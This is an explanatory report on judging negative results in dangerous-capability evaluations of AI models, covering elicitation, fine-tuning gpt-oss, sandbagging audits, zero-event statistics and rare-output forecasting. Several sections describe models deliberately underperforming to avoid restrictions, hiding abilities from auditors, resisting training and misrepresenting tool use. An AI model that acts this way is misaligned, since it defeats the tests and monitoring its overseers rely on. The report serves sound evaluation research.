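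Testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse is better than guessing at the missing answers. OpenAI ran such a version on some harder biology tests, including one where the model predicts how changes to a protein will affect its function. On that test, the ordinary version scored 0.40 and the version without refusals scored 0.35. Both scores were below the threshold of 0.60, so refusals probably don't explain the low result.

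Improving prompts takes almost no resources. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) mentions research in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Testers can try several wordings, add worked examples or tell the model to plan before it acts. They should do this on practice tasks, not on the test itself.

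Tools and scaffolding can matter far more than wording. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores with two kinds of scaffolding. The standard version carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, and Astra's best score with it was 62.7 percent. The other also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises the history when it gets long, and Astra's best score with it was 99.9 percent. The gap was widest at the "low" reasoning setting, where Astra scored 17.5 percent with the standard scaffolding and 98.0 percent with the other. The 99.9 percent result also cost less, at about $19,000, than the 62.7 percent result, at about $26,000.

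OpenAI had noticed the problem in July with an older model. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official scaffolding discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long, so the model had to work out the game again each time it moved. Fixing both faults raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

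ARC Prize defends its standard scaffolding as a way to compare models from different companies on equal terms. That is a reasonable way to rank models, but it is less suited to showing that a model can't do something. Someone who wants to misuse a model will use whatever settings work best, and OpenAI offers these two settings to any customer who builds software on its models.

OpenAI looked for the faults because a low score puzzled it. Companies want to do well on ARC-AGI-3, so they investigate when they don't. In a dangerous-capability test, a low score is good news for the developer, so a fault of the same size could easily go unnoticed. Puzzle games aren't dangerous, and the same correction might raise scores much less on hacking or biology tests, but a tester can't assume that without trying it.

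### More attempts and more computing power

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI, 2026) measures how much models gain from a larger token budget. The researchers tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, including two sets of hacking tasks, and allowed between 5 million and 100 million tokens per attempt. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, they allowed 5 million tokens, nearly 80 times the limit of about 64,000 that is typical in published tests. They also let the models submit answers repeatedly, and summarised a model's earlier work so that it could continue after its memory filled up.

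Larger budgets substantially improved results in several fields, including hacking and advanced mathematics. Newer models generally achieved more with the large budgets than older ones did. A budget adequate for last year's model may therefore be too small for this year's. A developer that keeps its budget fixed for consistency will understate the capabilities of its newest model the most.

How testers spend the budget matters too. Many separate short attempts helped most with questions that don't require ongoing work in a computer system, and least with tasks where the model has to build on its earlier work. Telling the model whether an answer was right helped on some benchmarks, because the model could keep searching. Attackers can usually see whether a break-in has worked, so a test that withholds this information may be harder than a real attack.

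McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve of performance against tokens instead of a single score. If the curve is still rising at the largest token budget, the test has measured only part of what the model can do. A flat curve is better evidence of a limit, but it can also come from a time-out, a cap on the number of steps or poor handling of long histories. Testers should read some of the failed runs to find out why the curve is flat.

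### Training the model on the task

The most demanding step is to train the model to do the dangerous thing and test it again. This can reveal an ability that prompts didn't bring out, but it can also teach the model something new. Greenblatt and colleagues don't count an ability that the prompt itself supplies. For example, asking a model to translate like a professional is a fair test of its French, but giving it a French dictionary is not. The distinction matters to someone asking whether a model is hiding an ability, but much less if anyone can download the model's weights, because an attacker can use the skill whether it is old or new.

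OpenAI faced that situation in August 2025 with gpt-oss, an open-weight model. A company can't recall published weights, and users can train away the refusals. So before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the larger gpt-oss model as capable as possible in biology and hacking (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could collect specialist data but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

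The researchers used reinforcement learning. They first rewarded the model for complying with requests, which brought refusals on unsafe prompts close to zero without damaging its other abilities. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and to answer specialist questions. For hacking, they gave it a command line and 264 capture-the-flag challenges, and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

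They compared the results with two kinds of model:

- **OpenAI's o3**, which was not open-weight. OpenAI had already judged it to be below its "High" capability level in both fields, so o3 served as a yardstick for how dangerous gpt-oss was in absolute terms.
- **DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking**, which were open-weight models that attackers could already download. They showed how much gpt-oss would add.

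In biology, training made a large difference. The released version scored zero on one set of long-form questions because it refused them all, while the trained version scored above the human expert baseline. But the trained version was worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others. On four tests from SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

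Training barely changed the model's hacking ability. The trained model did slightly better on the professional challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error, and o3 matched or beat it throughout. The researchers tried several other methods, such as training on successful runs by another model and letting gpt-oss choose among several possible next steps, but none added more than four percentage points. In five simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints.

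Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities available in open models but did not substantially advance them, and OpenAI released it. The study is much stronger evidence than a test of the released version would have been, because that version's score of zero on the long-form biology questions does not show what users could make it do. But the study is open to several objections, many of which the researchers raise themselves.

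First, the search may have been too weak. The training sets were small and incomplete, and the scaffolding was basic. Many of the hacking failures came from poor time management and giving up too early, which better scaffolding might fix. An attacker could also train the model on the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data.

The zeros on the simulated networks are also hard to interpret. When every model scores zero, the test can't show which is closest to succeeding. OpenAI expected that a security professional could solve all five networks, but had no human results to confirm this.

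The comparison with o3 also relies on OpenAI's assessment of o3. If OpenAI had underestimated o3, the finding that gpt-oss is generally weaker would be less reassuring. The comparison with open models probably errs on the side of caution. The researchers did not train the rival models in the same way, so they probably understated what attackers could already get elsewhere and overstated how much gpt-oss added. But a series of small additions can eventually make open models dangerous, so comparing each release only with the last one isn't enough.

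Finally, the weights stay public while methods improve. The study supports a claim about well-funded attackers using the methods of August 2025, but not about attackers using later methods.

### When the model may not be trying

All these steps work best if the model is doing its best. A sandbagging model isn't, and either the developer or the model itself can be the cause. Greenblatt and colleagues compare a developer hiding a model's abilities from auditors to Volkswagen hiding its cars' high emissions. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, add that a developer could also accidentally train a model to underperform, for example by trying to remove a dangerous skill and only suppressing it. The most worrying possibility is a model that underperforms because it has worked out that a high score would lead to restrictions.

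Sandbagging especially weakens negative results, because a model can fake a failure much more easily than a success. A model that can break into a network can hide that ability just by stopping early or making a plausible mistake, but one that lacks the ability can't fake a break-in, at least if the testers check the run for cheating.

Deliberate failure also makes repetition much less useful. If an honest model succeeds in one attempt out of five, it will fail twenty attempts in a row only about 1 percent of the time, so twenty failures are strong evidence that its success rate is lower than one in five. But a model that is deliberately failing will fail all twenty, so testers who only increase the number of attempts may collect more of the same misleading result.

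A model has to recognise a test to sandbag selectively, and recent models often write that they suspect they are being tested. Apollo Research spent three days testing a near-final version of Astra for deception and sabotage. OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41 percent of samples at the second-highest reasoning setting, compared with 28 percent for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's figure was 51 percent. Apollo said that, because of this awareness and the short testing period, low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about how well aligned the model was.

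Apollo was measuring propensity, but evaluation awareness matters for capability too. In one hacking test, when Astra reasoned about how it was being tested, it mostly considered whether the task was deliberately impossible. A model that concludes that it is may stop trying without any wish to deceive. Realistic tasks help but don't solve the problem. When OpenAI replayed its employees' past coding tasks, Astra's reasoning still showed signs of evaluation awareness in nearly 10 percent of them. These figures include only awareness that the model put in writing.

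A model's awareness that it is being tested isn't evidence of sandbagging, since a student who recognises an exam usually tries harder. Some evidence suggests that models can underperform strategically. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) cites 2024 research in which some leading models did so without direct instructions, though Taylor and colleagues point out that such results came from specially constructed scenarios. How often this happens in ordinary capability tests is unknown, and failed tests can't settle the question because they look the same whether a model lacks the capability or is hiding it.

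### Tests with known answers

Researchers can measure how well their methods bring out hidden abilities by testing them on models whose hidden abilities they already know. Greenblatt and colleagues introduced password-locked models for this purpose in 2024. These models perform a task well if the prompt contains a password and badly otherwise. Researchers can measure a model's true level with the password, then try to bring out the ability without it and see how close they get.

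Further training worked well. On tasks that needed a long answer, such as writing code, training on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples. Training on one kind of problem also tended to recover hidden ability on other kinds. When good demonstrations weren't available but the researchers could tell a good answer from a bad one, reinforcement learning often recovered most of the ability.

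The method was less reliable when the demonstrations were poor. This could become a serious problem if a model's hidden ability exceeds what people can do, because then nobody could write a good demonstration. Hacking is a partial exception, since a program can reward the model for successful attacks.

The password-locked models of 2024 were small, and the researchers knew the models had hidden abilities. AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic set a harder problem in the auditing games that Taylor and colleagues published in December 2025. A red team prepared five models, two of which hid some of their ability, and a blue team had to work out which models were hiding ability. The blue team had 160 person-hours without permission to train the models, then 80 with permission.

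| Model | What the red team knew | Blue team without training | Blue team with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Hid ability on many tasks | Missed | Caught |
| Oak | Hid ability on a hacking test | Caught | Missed |
| Maple | Hid nothing | False alarm | Cleared |
| Baobab | Hid nothing | False alarm | False alarm |
| Yew | Hid nothing | False alarm | False alarm |

The blue team caught one of the two sandbagging models in each phase. It falsely accused all three other models in the first phase and two of them in the second. After the first phase, it was confident that Cedar was the only model fit for release. In an easier trial game with different models, it had caught one of two sandbaggers and raised no false alarms.

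Most of the first-phase mistakes came from reading transcripts and trying prompts. The team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts, while harmless oddities in the other models looked like deliberate errors. The prompts ranged from worked examples to Bible verses, and even unrelated text sometimes raised the scores of models that had nothing to hide. Measurements of the models' internal activity correctly pointed to Cedar but also gave false alarms, and the team didn't trust them enough to change its verdict.

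Training on one correct demonstration of the test task recovered the full ability of both sandbagging models. The blue team caught Cedar this way but ran out of time to try it on Oak's hacking test. Training Oak on other tasks had no effect, so the team wrongly became less suspicious of it. When the researchers trained Oak on the right task after the game, its score rose by about 35 percentage points. Training the models to stop refusing recovered none of their hidden ability, so testing a version without refusals does not protect against sandbagging.

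The successful method also improved some of the honest models. Baobab, for example, gained 10 points on a science test, which kept the blue team suspicious of it. Oak gained far more than the 13 points its password unlocked, so training probably taught it something new as well as revealing what it had hidden. Further training is therefore better at removing sandbagging than at proving that it happened. That is acceptable for a developer who only needs to know how dangerous a model could become, because an inflated score errs on the side of caution, but an auditor who wants to accuse a company of deception needs stronger evidence.

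These results don't give a usable detection rate. One success in two is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 99 percent, and Taylor and colleagues say that ten models and one blue team are too few to estimate the rate (the next section explains how to use one). The red team had also trained its models directly to underperform. A model that developed the behaviour in another way might be easier to catch, because it might reveal its plan in its reasoning, or harder, because it might resist further training.

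Later research has added tools but not a reliable detector. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that altering a model's internal activity while it runs can recover hidden ability in password-locked models as well as further training does. However, a correction that worked for one way of hiding ability didn't transfer to another. According to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), detectors that read internal signals vary between models and generalise poorly across types of deception. Researchers have also looked for models that score worse than random guessing, which would suggest that the models can identify the right answers and are avoiding them. *Option-Order Randomisation* describes a pilot in which small models told to underperform didn't score below chance.

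If a model still fails a task after reinforcement learning, that supports a stronger safety case than failure after prompting, but *Exploration Hacking* (2026) warns that a model that recognises the training's purpose might resist it.

### What the Astra finding does to claims of absence

In September 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly. The finding comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to underperform, so it isn't evidence that Astra does this without being told to.

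OpenAI's monitoring can't confirm that Astra tried on the tests. This doesn't affect conclusions that Astra has an ability, including OpenAI's judgement that it reaches the company's Critical level in cybersecurity. It does weaken conclusions that Astra lacks an ability, including the findings that it is below the Critical level in biology and below the High level in AI self-improvement. Both findings may well be correct, but a clean monitoring report adds little to them. Readers should look for support that depends less on the model's cooperation, such as results after training on the same kind of task or evidence from outside the tests.

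The finding also makes access to a model's reasoning less useful to outside evaluators. They should still read the reasoning because it may contain an admission, but the absence of one is now weak evidence.

### When to stop looking

Testing can always continue, so developers need a rule, preferably written before the results come in, for deciding when a search that finds no dangerous capability has been thorough enough. The most useful rule compares the search with what a likely attacker could do.

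*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's policy that elicitation should reflect the resources of the attackers the developer is worried about. It credits the policy for this but asks for more detail on those resources, such as the computing power an attacker might use for further training. The criticism is fair, because without figures the developer can stop elicitation whenever it likes.

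A reasonable rule would let testers stop when all of the following are true:

1. **They have matched or exceeded the attacker's resources.** These include skill, tools, money, the number of attempts and, if the attacker could get the weights, further training.
2. **More effort no longer helps.** The curve of performance against computing power is flat up to the attacker's budget, and the flatness isn't the result of a time-out or a cap.
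3. **The best result is below the threshold by a clear margin.** The margin should be larger than the gains from the last few methods they tried, since the next method might add as much again.
4. **The same methods have worked elsewhere.** They have brought out the ability in a model known to have it, and recovered hidden ability in a model prepared for the purpose.
5. **They have checked for underperformance.** At a minimum, they have trained the model on correct examples of the test task and tested it again on new ones.

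The number of attempts is the easiest resource to underestimate. Suppose an attacker has $50,000, enough for 500 attempts at $100 each. If the model succeeds once in 200 attempts on average, the attacker has about a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A tester who makes ten attempts has only a 5 percent chance of seeing a success. The tester should either make more attempts or break the task into stages and estimate how often the model gets through each one.

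Some attackers can't make that many attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional hacking challenges. They thought this might be practical for a well-resourced group privately searching published code for flaws, but would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. The same model could therefore exceed the threshold for only one of these attackers, so testers should apply the rule separately to each.

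Testers usually have less time than attackers, who can keep working on a model for years after its release. Testers can partly compensate by putting more resources into each attempt, switching off refusals, and telling the model when it has succeeded. They still can't try methods that nobody has invented yet, so a decision to stop testing should specify a date or event, such as the release of much better scaffolding, after which testing will resume.

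The rule works best for amateurs and ordinary criminals, whose resources a developer can realistically exceed. It is much harder to satisfy for government hackers, who may have better methods than the testers. It can't be satisfied at all if the concern is a model acting on its own, because then there is no attacker whose effort the testers could match.

Deadlines often end a search before this work is complete. Testers who run out of time should report which conditions they met and which they didn't, and the developer should describe the result as an unfinished search that found nothing.

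## Calculating what a negative result rules out

When a model fails every attempt at a test, its testers can calculate how high its success rate might still be. If they can estimate how likely the test was to catch a capable model, they can also calculate how much the failures should change a reader's belief that the model has the capability. The arithmetic is simple, and most of the difficulty is in the assumptions.

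### When every attempt fails

If a model has probability p of succeeding on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. A model that succeeds 30 percent of the time will fail three attempts in a row 34 percent of the time, but ten in a row only 3 percent of the time. Three failures are therefore very weak evidence against a 30 percent success rate, and ten are fairly strong.

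To find an upper limit for p, the tester asks which success rate would make an unbroken run of failures only 5 percent likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true success rate were above the 95 percent upper limit, a test of n attempts would produce at least one success more than 95 percent of the time. When n is large, the limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this shortcut to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for groups of more than 30 patients.

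| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper limit on the success rate | Shortcut, 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A tester can also use the formula in reverse to work out how many attempts a test needs. Supporting the earlier claim that a model takes over a network in fewer than one attempt in twenty would require 59 attempts, all of them failures. A single success would disprove a claim that the model can't do the task at all, but not necessarily a claim about its success rate. In a test of 300 attempts, for example, one success raises the upper limit from 1.0 to about 1.6 percent.

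The requirement is much harder to meet when attackers can retry. To show with 95 percent confidence that an attacker who can make 500 attempts has less than a 10 percent chance of succeeding even once, a tester would need about 14,200 failures in a row, about 28 times the attacker's number of attempts. At $100 per attempt, the test would cost about $1.4 million. Most testers couldn't afford that, so they often have to test separate stages of the task instead.

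If an attack has two stages and the model fails all 30 attempts at each, the 95 percent upper limit on its success rate is 9.5 percent for each stage, and multiplying the two gives 0.9 percent. This combined limit is more cautious than a 95 percent limit needs to be, because the tester would have to be unlucky in both stages for both rates to be so high. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes this point about medical risks. When a developer makes many separate claims, however, the limits taken together are less cautious than 95 percent. If it tests 20 claims at that level, the chance that at least one limit is too low could be as high as 64 percent.

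An upper limit is also a poor estimate of the success rate. If one model has failed all 10 of its attempts and another has failed all 300, their limits are 26 and 1 percent, but the first may be no more dangerous than the second. Its limit is higher because it has had fewer tests. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that using such limits as conservative estimates may backfire when they inform a later decision. Formulas meant to assume nothing in advance don't solve the problem, because they give different answers. After ten failures, two common formulas, 1/(n + 2) and 0.5/(n + 1), estimate the success rate at 8.3 and 4.5 percent. The paper recommends stating what is already known about the risk and including it in the calculation.

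### What the attempts have in common

The formula assumes that each attempt is an independent, random draw from the situations in the claim, which is rarely true of real tests. A tester might report 300 failures after giving a model 30 attempts at each of ten tasks. Suppose the model always succeeds at one in five tasks of this kind and always fails the rest. There is about an 11 percent chance that all ten tasks would be ones it can't do, and it would then fail all 300 attempts. For estimating the share of such tasks the model can do, the sample size is closer to 10 than to 300, and the upper limit is closer to 26 percent than to 1 percent.

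Using many tasks with one attempt each can mislead in the other direction. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to several small open-weight models trained to refuse them. When they took only the answer that Llama-3.1-8B's settings favoured, it was harmful for 1.6 percent of the questions. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each question, 74 percent of the questions produced at least one harmful answer. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0 to 27.1 percent.

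These models usually refused, so the experiment measured the reliability of their refusals more than their abilities. The large figures also depend on the program that judged the answers. If that judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a question that received 10,000 harmless answers would still have a 63 percent chance of being flagged at least once. But the basic result is plausible, and it means a tester needs both enough questions and enough answers to each.

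Running more attempts does not correct a fault that affects all of them. If the scaffolding discards the model's notes after every step, 3,000 failures support an upper limit of 0.1 percent on the success rate only for the model with that scaffolding. They don't support any limit for the model with better scaffolding, or with a different checkpoint, prompts, tools or budget.

### What a failure should do to a reader's belief

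The upper limit doesn't give the probability that a model has a dangerous capability. That also depends on how likely the capability was before the test, which statisticians call the prior probability, and on the test's detection probability. Bayes' rule combines them. If the prior is c, the detection probability is d, and models without the capability never pass, then after a failed test:

P(capable | failed) = c(1 − d) / [c(1 − d) + (1 − c)]

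Suppose that 30 out of 100 models have the capability. A test that catches 90 percent of capable models will catch 27 of the 30 and miss 3. The 70 models that lack the capability also fail the test, so 73 models fail in total, and a model that fails has about a 4 percent chance (3 in 73) of being capable. If the test caught only 10 percent of capable models, it would miss 27, and a model that failed would have about a 28 percent chance (27 in 97) of being capable, hardly lower than the 30 percent chance before the test.

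| Prior probability | After failing a test that detects 90% | Detects 50% | Detects 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 5% | 9% |
| 30% | 4% | 18% | 28% |
| 60% | 13% | 43% | 57% |

The developer and a suspicious government might start from the top and bottom rows. A negative result on a strong test narrows the gap between their estimates from 50 percentage points to 12, while one on a weak test narrows it only to 48. The assumption that incapable models never pass makes little difference. If one in ten of them passed by exploiting a fault, the 4 percent figure would rise only to 4.5 percent.

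The probability of detecting a capability is the chance that the set-up can bring it out at all, multiplied by the chance that the model then succeeds at least once in the attempts made. Suppose inadequate scaffolding or sandbagging would make one capable model in five fail every attempt, while the other four would succeed in 30 percent of attempts. If the tester starts with a 30 percent prior that the model has the capability, ten failures reduce that probability to 8.7 percent, and further failures cannot reduce it below 7.9 percent. After ten attempts, the tester would do better to spend the rest of the money on different scaffolding or on training the model.

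Combining two checks helps only if they would fail for different reasons. If a model has a 30 percent prior probability of being capable, a negative result from a check that detects half of all capable models lowers that probability to about 18 percent. Two independent checks of this kind would together detect three quarters of capable models, and negative results from both would lower the probability to about 10 percent. If both checks miss the same sandbagging models, the second adds nothing and the probability stays at about 18 percent.

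When nobody knows the detection probability, the probability that a model has the capability after a negative result could be anywhere from zero up to the prior, so the test supports no definite conclusion. Measured detection rates don't yet narrow this range much. The auditing games had one success in two, which gives a range of roughly 1 to 99 percent for the detection probability and would leave a 30 percent prior somewhere between 0.4 and 29.8 percent. If a tester can defend even a rough minimum, such as "this test would catch at least half of capable models", readers can calculate an upper limit on the probability that remains.

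### Outputs too rare to appear in a test

A company may test a model on thousands of examples and then release it to millions of people. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that deployed models process billions of queries a day. If a harmful answer appears in none of 3,000 test queries, the upper limit on its rate is 0.1 percent. At a billion similar queries a day, that rate could still produce a million harmful answers daily. Even an answer that appears once in a million queries would appear about a thousand times a day.

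Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried to forecast such answers from a test in which none appeared. Their method uses the fact that a query which gets a refusal on one attempt may have a small chance of getting a harmful answer on the next. It has four steps:

1. Estimate each query's chance, p, of bringing out the behaviour, either by sampling many answers or by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to a particular text.
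2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest.
3. Fit a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected after release.

An invented example shows how quickly the risk can grow with the number of queries. Suppose the most dangerous query in 100 has a one in a million chance of bringing out the behaviour, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a one in a thousand chance. The tenfold increase in queries has halved the logarithm of the probability. If each further tenfold increase halves it again, the most dangerous query in 10,000 would bring out the behaviour about 3 percent of the time, and the most dangerous in 100,000 about 18 percent. A tester who ran 1,000 queries once each would probably not have seen the behaviour.

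The researchers tested this on Claude models with generated queries asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest p among 90,000, their forecast was within a factor of ten of the right answer in 86 percent of cases. Across all the sizes they tried, 72 percent of forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the highest p 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that extrapolated from the average query.

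A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of one in a thousand would count as accurate if the truth were one in a hundred. Such a forecast is still far more informative than a report that none of 900 queries worked. But most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular sentence or keyword, because this takes little compute, while an attacker would be satisfied with any useful answer. Angell and colleagues also criticise relying on such hand-made substitutes. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers, Jones and colleagues correctly forecast in 75 percent of cases whether at least one query would work more than half the time.

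The method has two larger limits. The researchers never forecast more than a thousandfold increase in queries, because they needed to check the forecasts, but the increase from a test to public release can be far larger. They also drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source, whereas real attackers change their queries when they see what works. The method would miss a backdoor too, because ordinary queries would not contain its trigger.

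Later methods also depend on the choice of queries. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) search in stages. For example, they might find the prompts that produce the most extreme 10 percent of answers, then generate similar prompts and find the most extreme 10 percent of those. After three stages, they reach behaviour with a probability of one in a thousand without running thousands of random prompts. They used this method to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers, in some cases with as few as 200 trials. But the estimates varied substantially with the model that supplied the prompts, and the researchers warn against reading them as rates in real use. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead trains a model so that forecasts of its worst failures become more accurate. Because this changes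 the model, it is less useful for judging an existing one.

OpenAI has tried to make test queries realistic by replaying real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) removed identifying details from users' conversations with an older model, deleted the older model's last answer, and had the new model write another. Before looking at what GPT-5.4 did after release, they recorded a prediction that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 0.003 percent or higher.

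Stating the rate makes this a much better claim of absence than "we found no new problems". By the 3/n shortcut, supporting a limit of 0.003 percent would take about 100,000 conversations without a single case, or 200,000 if the automated reviewer noticed only half of all cases. The claim covers only the kind of traffic the researchers sampled, which left out business customers, programming agents and conversations with attached files.

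The same study shows that a forecast can be far off for reasons unrelated to sample size. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would engage in "calculator hacking" in 1.7 cases per 100,000. This is OpenAI's name for a model using its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, such as tools that behaved differently. An ordinary confidence interval would not have covered this error, because it accounts only for random sampling error.

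OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 times across several releases, so the 21-fold error was exceptional. OpenAI says it can't expect to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of one million. OpenAI therefore also recommends targeted attacks on the model. These are essential for dangerous capabilities, since a sample of ordinary conversations may contain nobody who is seriously trying to build a weapon.

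### "No significant difference"

Experiments with human users raise a similar problem. One experiment might give one group of novices an AI model and another only the internet, then compare how many in each group complete a dangerous task. If the difference is not statistically significant, people can easily mistake that for evidence that the model had no effect.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience and worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The tasks used harmless materials to model the process of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Half the participants, chosen at random, could use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies'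 safety filters off. The others could search the internet but not use AI.

To succeed on the main measure, a participant had to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce virus particles. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant, but these results alone are compatible with AI doing anything from cutting the success rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

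Too few people succeeded for the trial to settle the question. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, they calculate that the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By Bayes' rule, a reader who had put the chance of a doubling at 30 percent and otherwise expected no effect should lower that chance only to about 22 percent on learning that the difference was not significant.

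Other results from the trial suggest that AI helped a little. Participants with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95 percent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that it helped at all at about 85 percent. They devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison would have been with more successes.

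The paper concludes that mid-2025 models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex laboratory work. That is fair if "substantially" means by a factor of more than about 2.6, but the results don't rule out a doubling, which a government might consider very serious. The results also don't cover newer models or more skilled users. Forty percent of the participants with AI never uploaded an image for it to analyse.

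To claim that a model makes no important difference, researchers need an equivalence test. An ordinary trial starts from the assumption that there is no effect and asks whether the data contradict it. An equivalence test starts from the assumption that there is an important effect and asks whether the data contradict that. The steps are:

1. Before the trial, choose the smallest effect that would matter, called the margin. For instance, the researchers might decide that an increase of 1.5 times would require stronger safeguards.
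2. Run the trial and calculate a confidence interval for the effect.
3. Claim equivalence only if the whole interval lies inside the margin. If any part lies outside, the question remains open.

A full equivalence test has an upper and a lower margin. For a dangerous capability, only the upper margin matters, because a model that makes novices worse at building weapons is not a safety concern.

The pooled estimate from the Hong trial would fail with a margin of 1.5, because its interval extends to 2.62, but it would pass with a margin of 3. Researchers must therefore choose the margin before they see the data. The trial had no margin because Hong and colleagues designed it to find out whether AI helped, so it would be unfair to criticise them for not proving that any benefit was below a set limit.

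Ruling out an increase in the success rate from 6 to 9 percent would take a much larger trial. If AI has no effect and 6 percent of both groups succeed, researchers would need roughly 1,600 people in each group for a 90 percent chance of ruling out that increase, compared with 77 and 76 in this trial. Ruling out a doubling would still require about 560 in each group. An eight-week laboratory course for 3,200 novices is hardly practical, so researchers would do better to choose easier tasks or measure partial progress, which gives them more successes to compare. They would then have to show that these measures predict success at the whole task.

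A trial is more likely to find equivalence wrongly when participants drop out, ignore the model or use it badly, because the two groups then become more alike. In the Hong trial, 25 people left early or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counted them as failures. Among the remaining participants, 80 percent of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63 percent of the other group, a significant difference. An equivalence trial therefore needs a check that participants used the model well, or that a capable assistant would have made a visible difference in the same laboratory.

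### How many items an inspector should check

Inspectors use the same arithmetic as testers when they check a company's records. If a fraction f of the items is false and an inspector picks n at random, the chance of finding at least one false item is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 10 percent of the items are false, 22 random checks give a 90 percent chance of finding at least one. This calculation assumes a very long list. On a short list, each genuine item the inspector rules out raises the chance that the next check finds a false one, so 20 checks are enough for a list of 100. The calculation also assumes that the inspector always recognises a false item. If the inspector would recognise only half of them, the inspector needs 45 checks instead of 22.

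Nuclear inspectors have used such formulas for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors start from the amount of missing material they must not overlook and work out how many items a cheater would have to falsify to obtain it. They then choose a sample size based on the probability of finding at least one of those items, as Krieger and Burr explain in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*.

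The cheater can choose between falsifying a few items completely and many items slightly. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) describes calculating the detection probability across this range. Imagine a store of 1,000 containers with one kilogram in each, where a loss of eight kilograms would matter. A cheater who takes a tenth of the material from 80 containers has falsified 8 percent of them. About 28 checks would have a 90 percent chance of including one, though the inspectors would need accurate scales to notice the loss. A cheater who empties eight containers has falsified only 0.8 percent. Anyone who opened one would notice, but the inspectors would have to open about 250 containers for the same 90 percent chance of finding one. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans*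 models the second strategy, in which the operator takes everything from as few items as possible.

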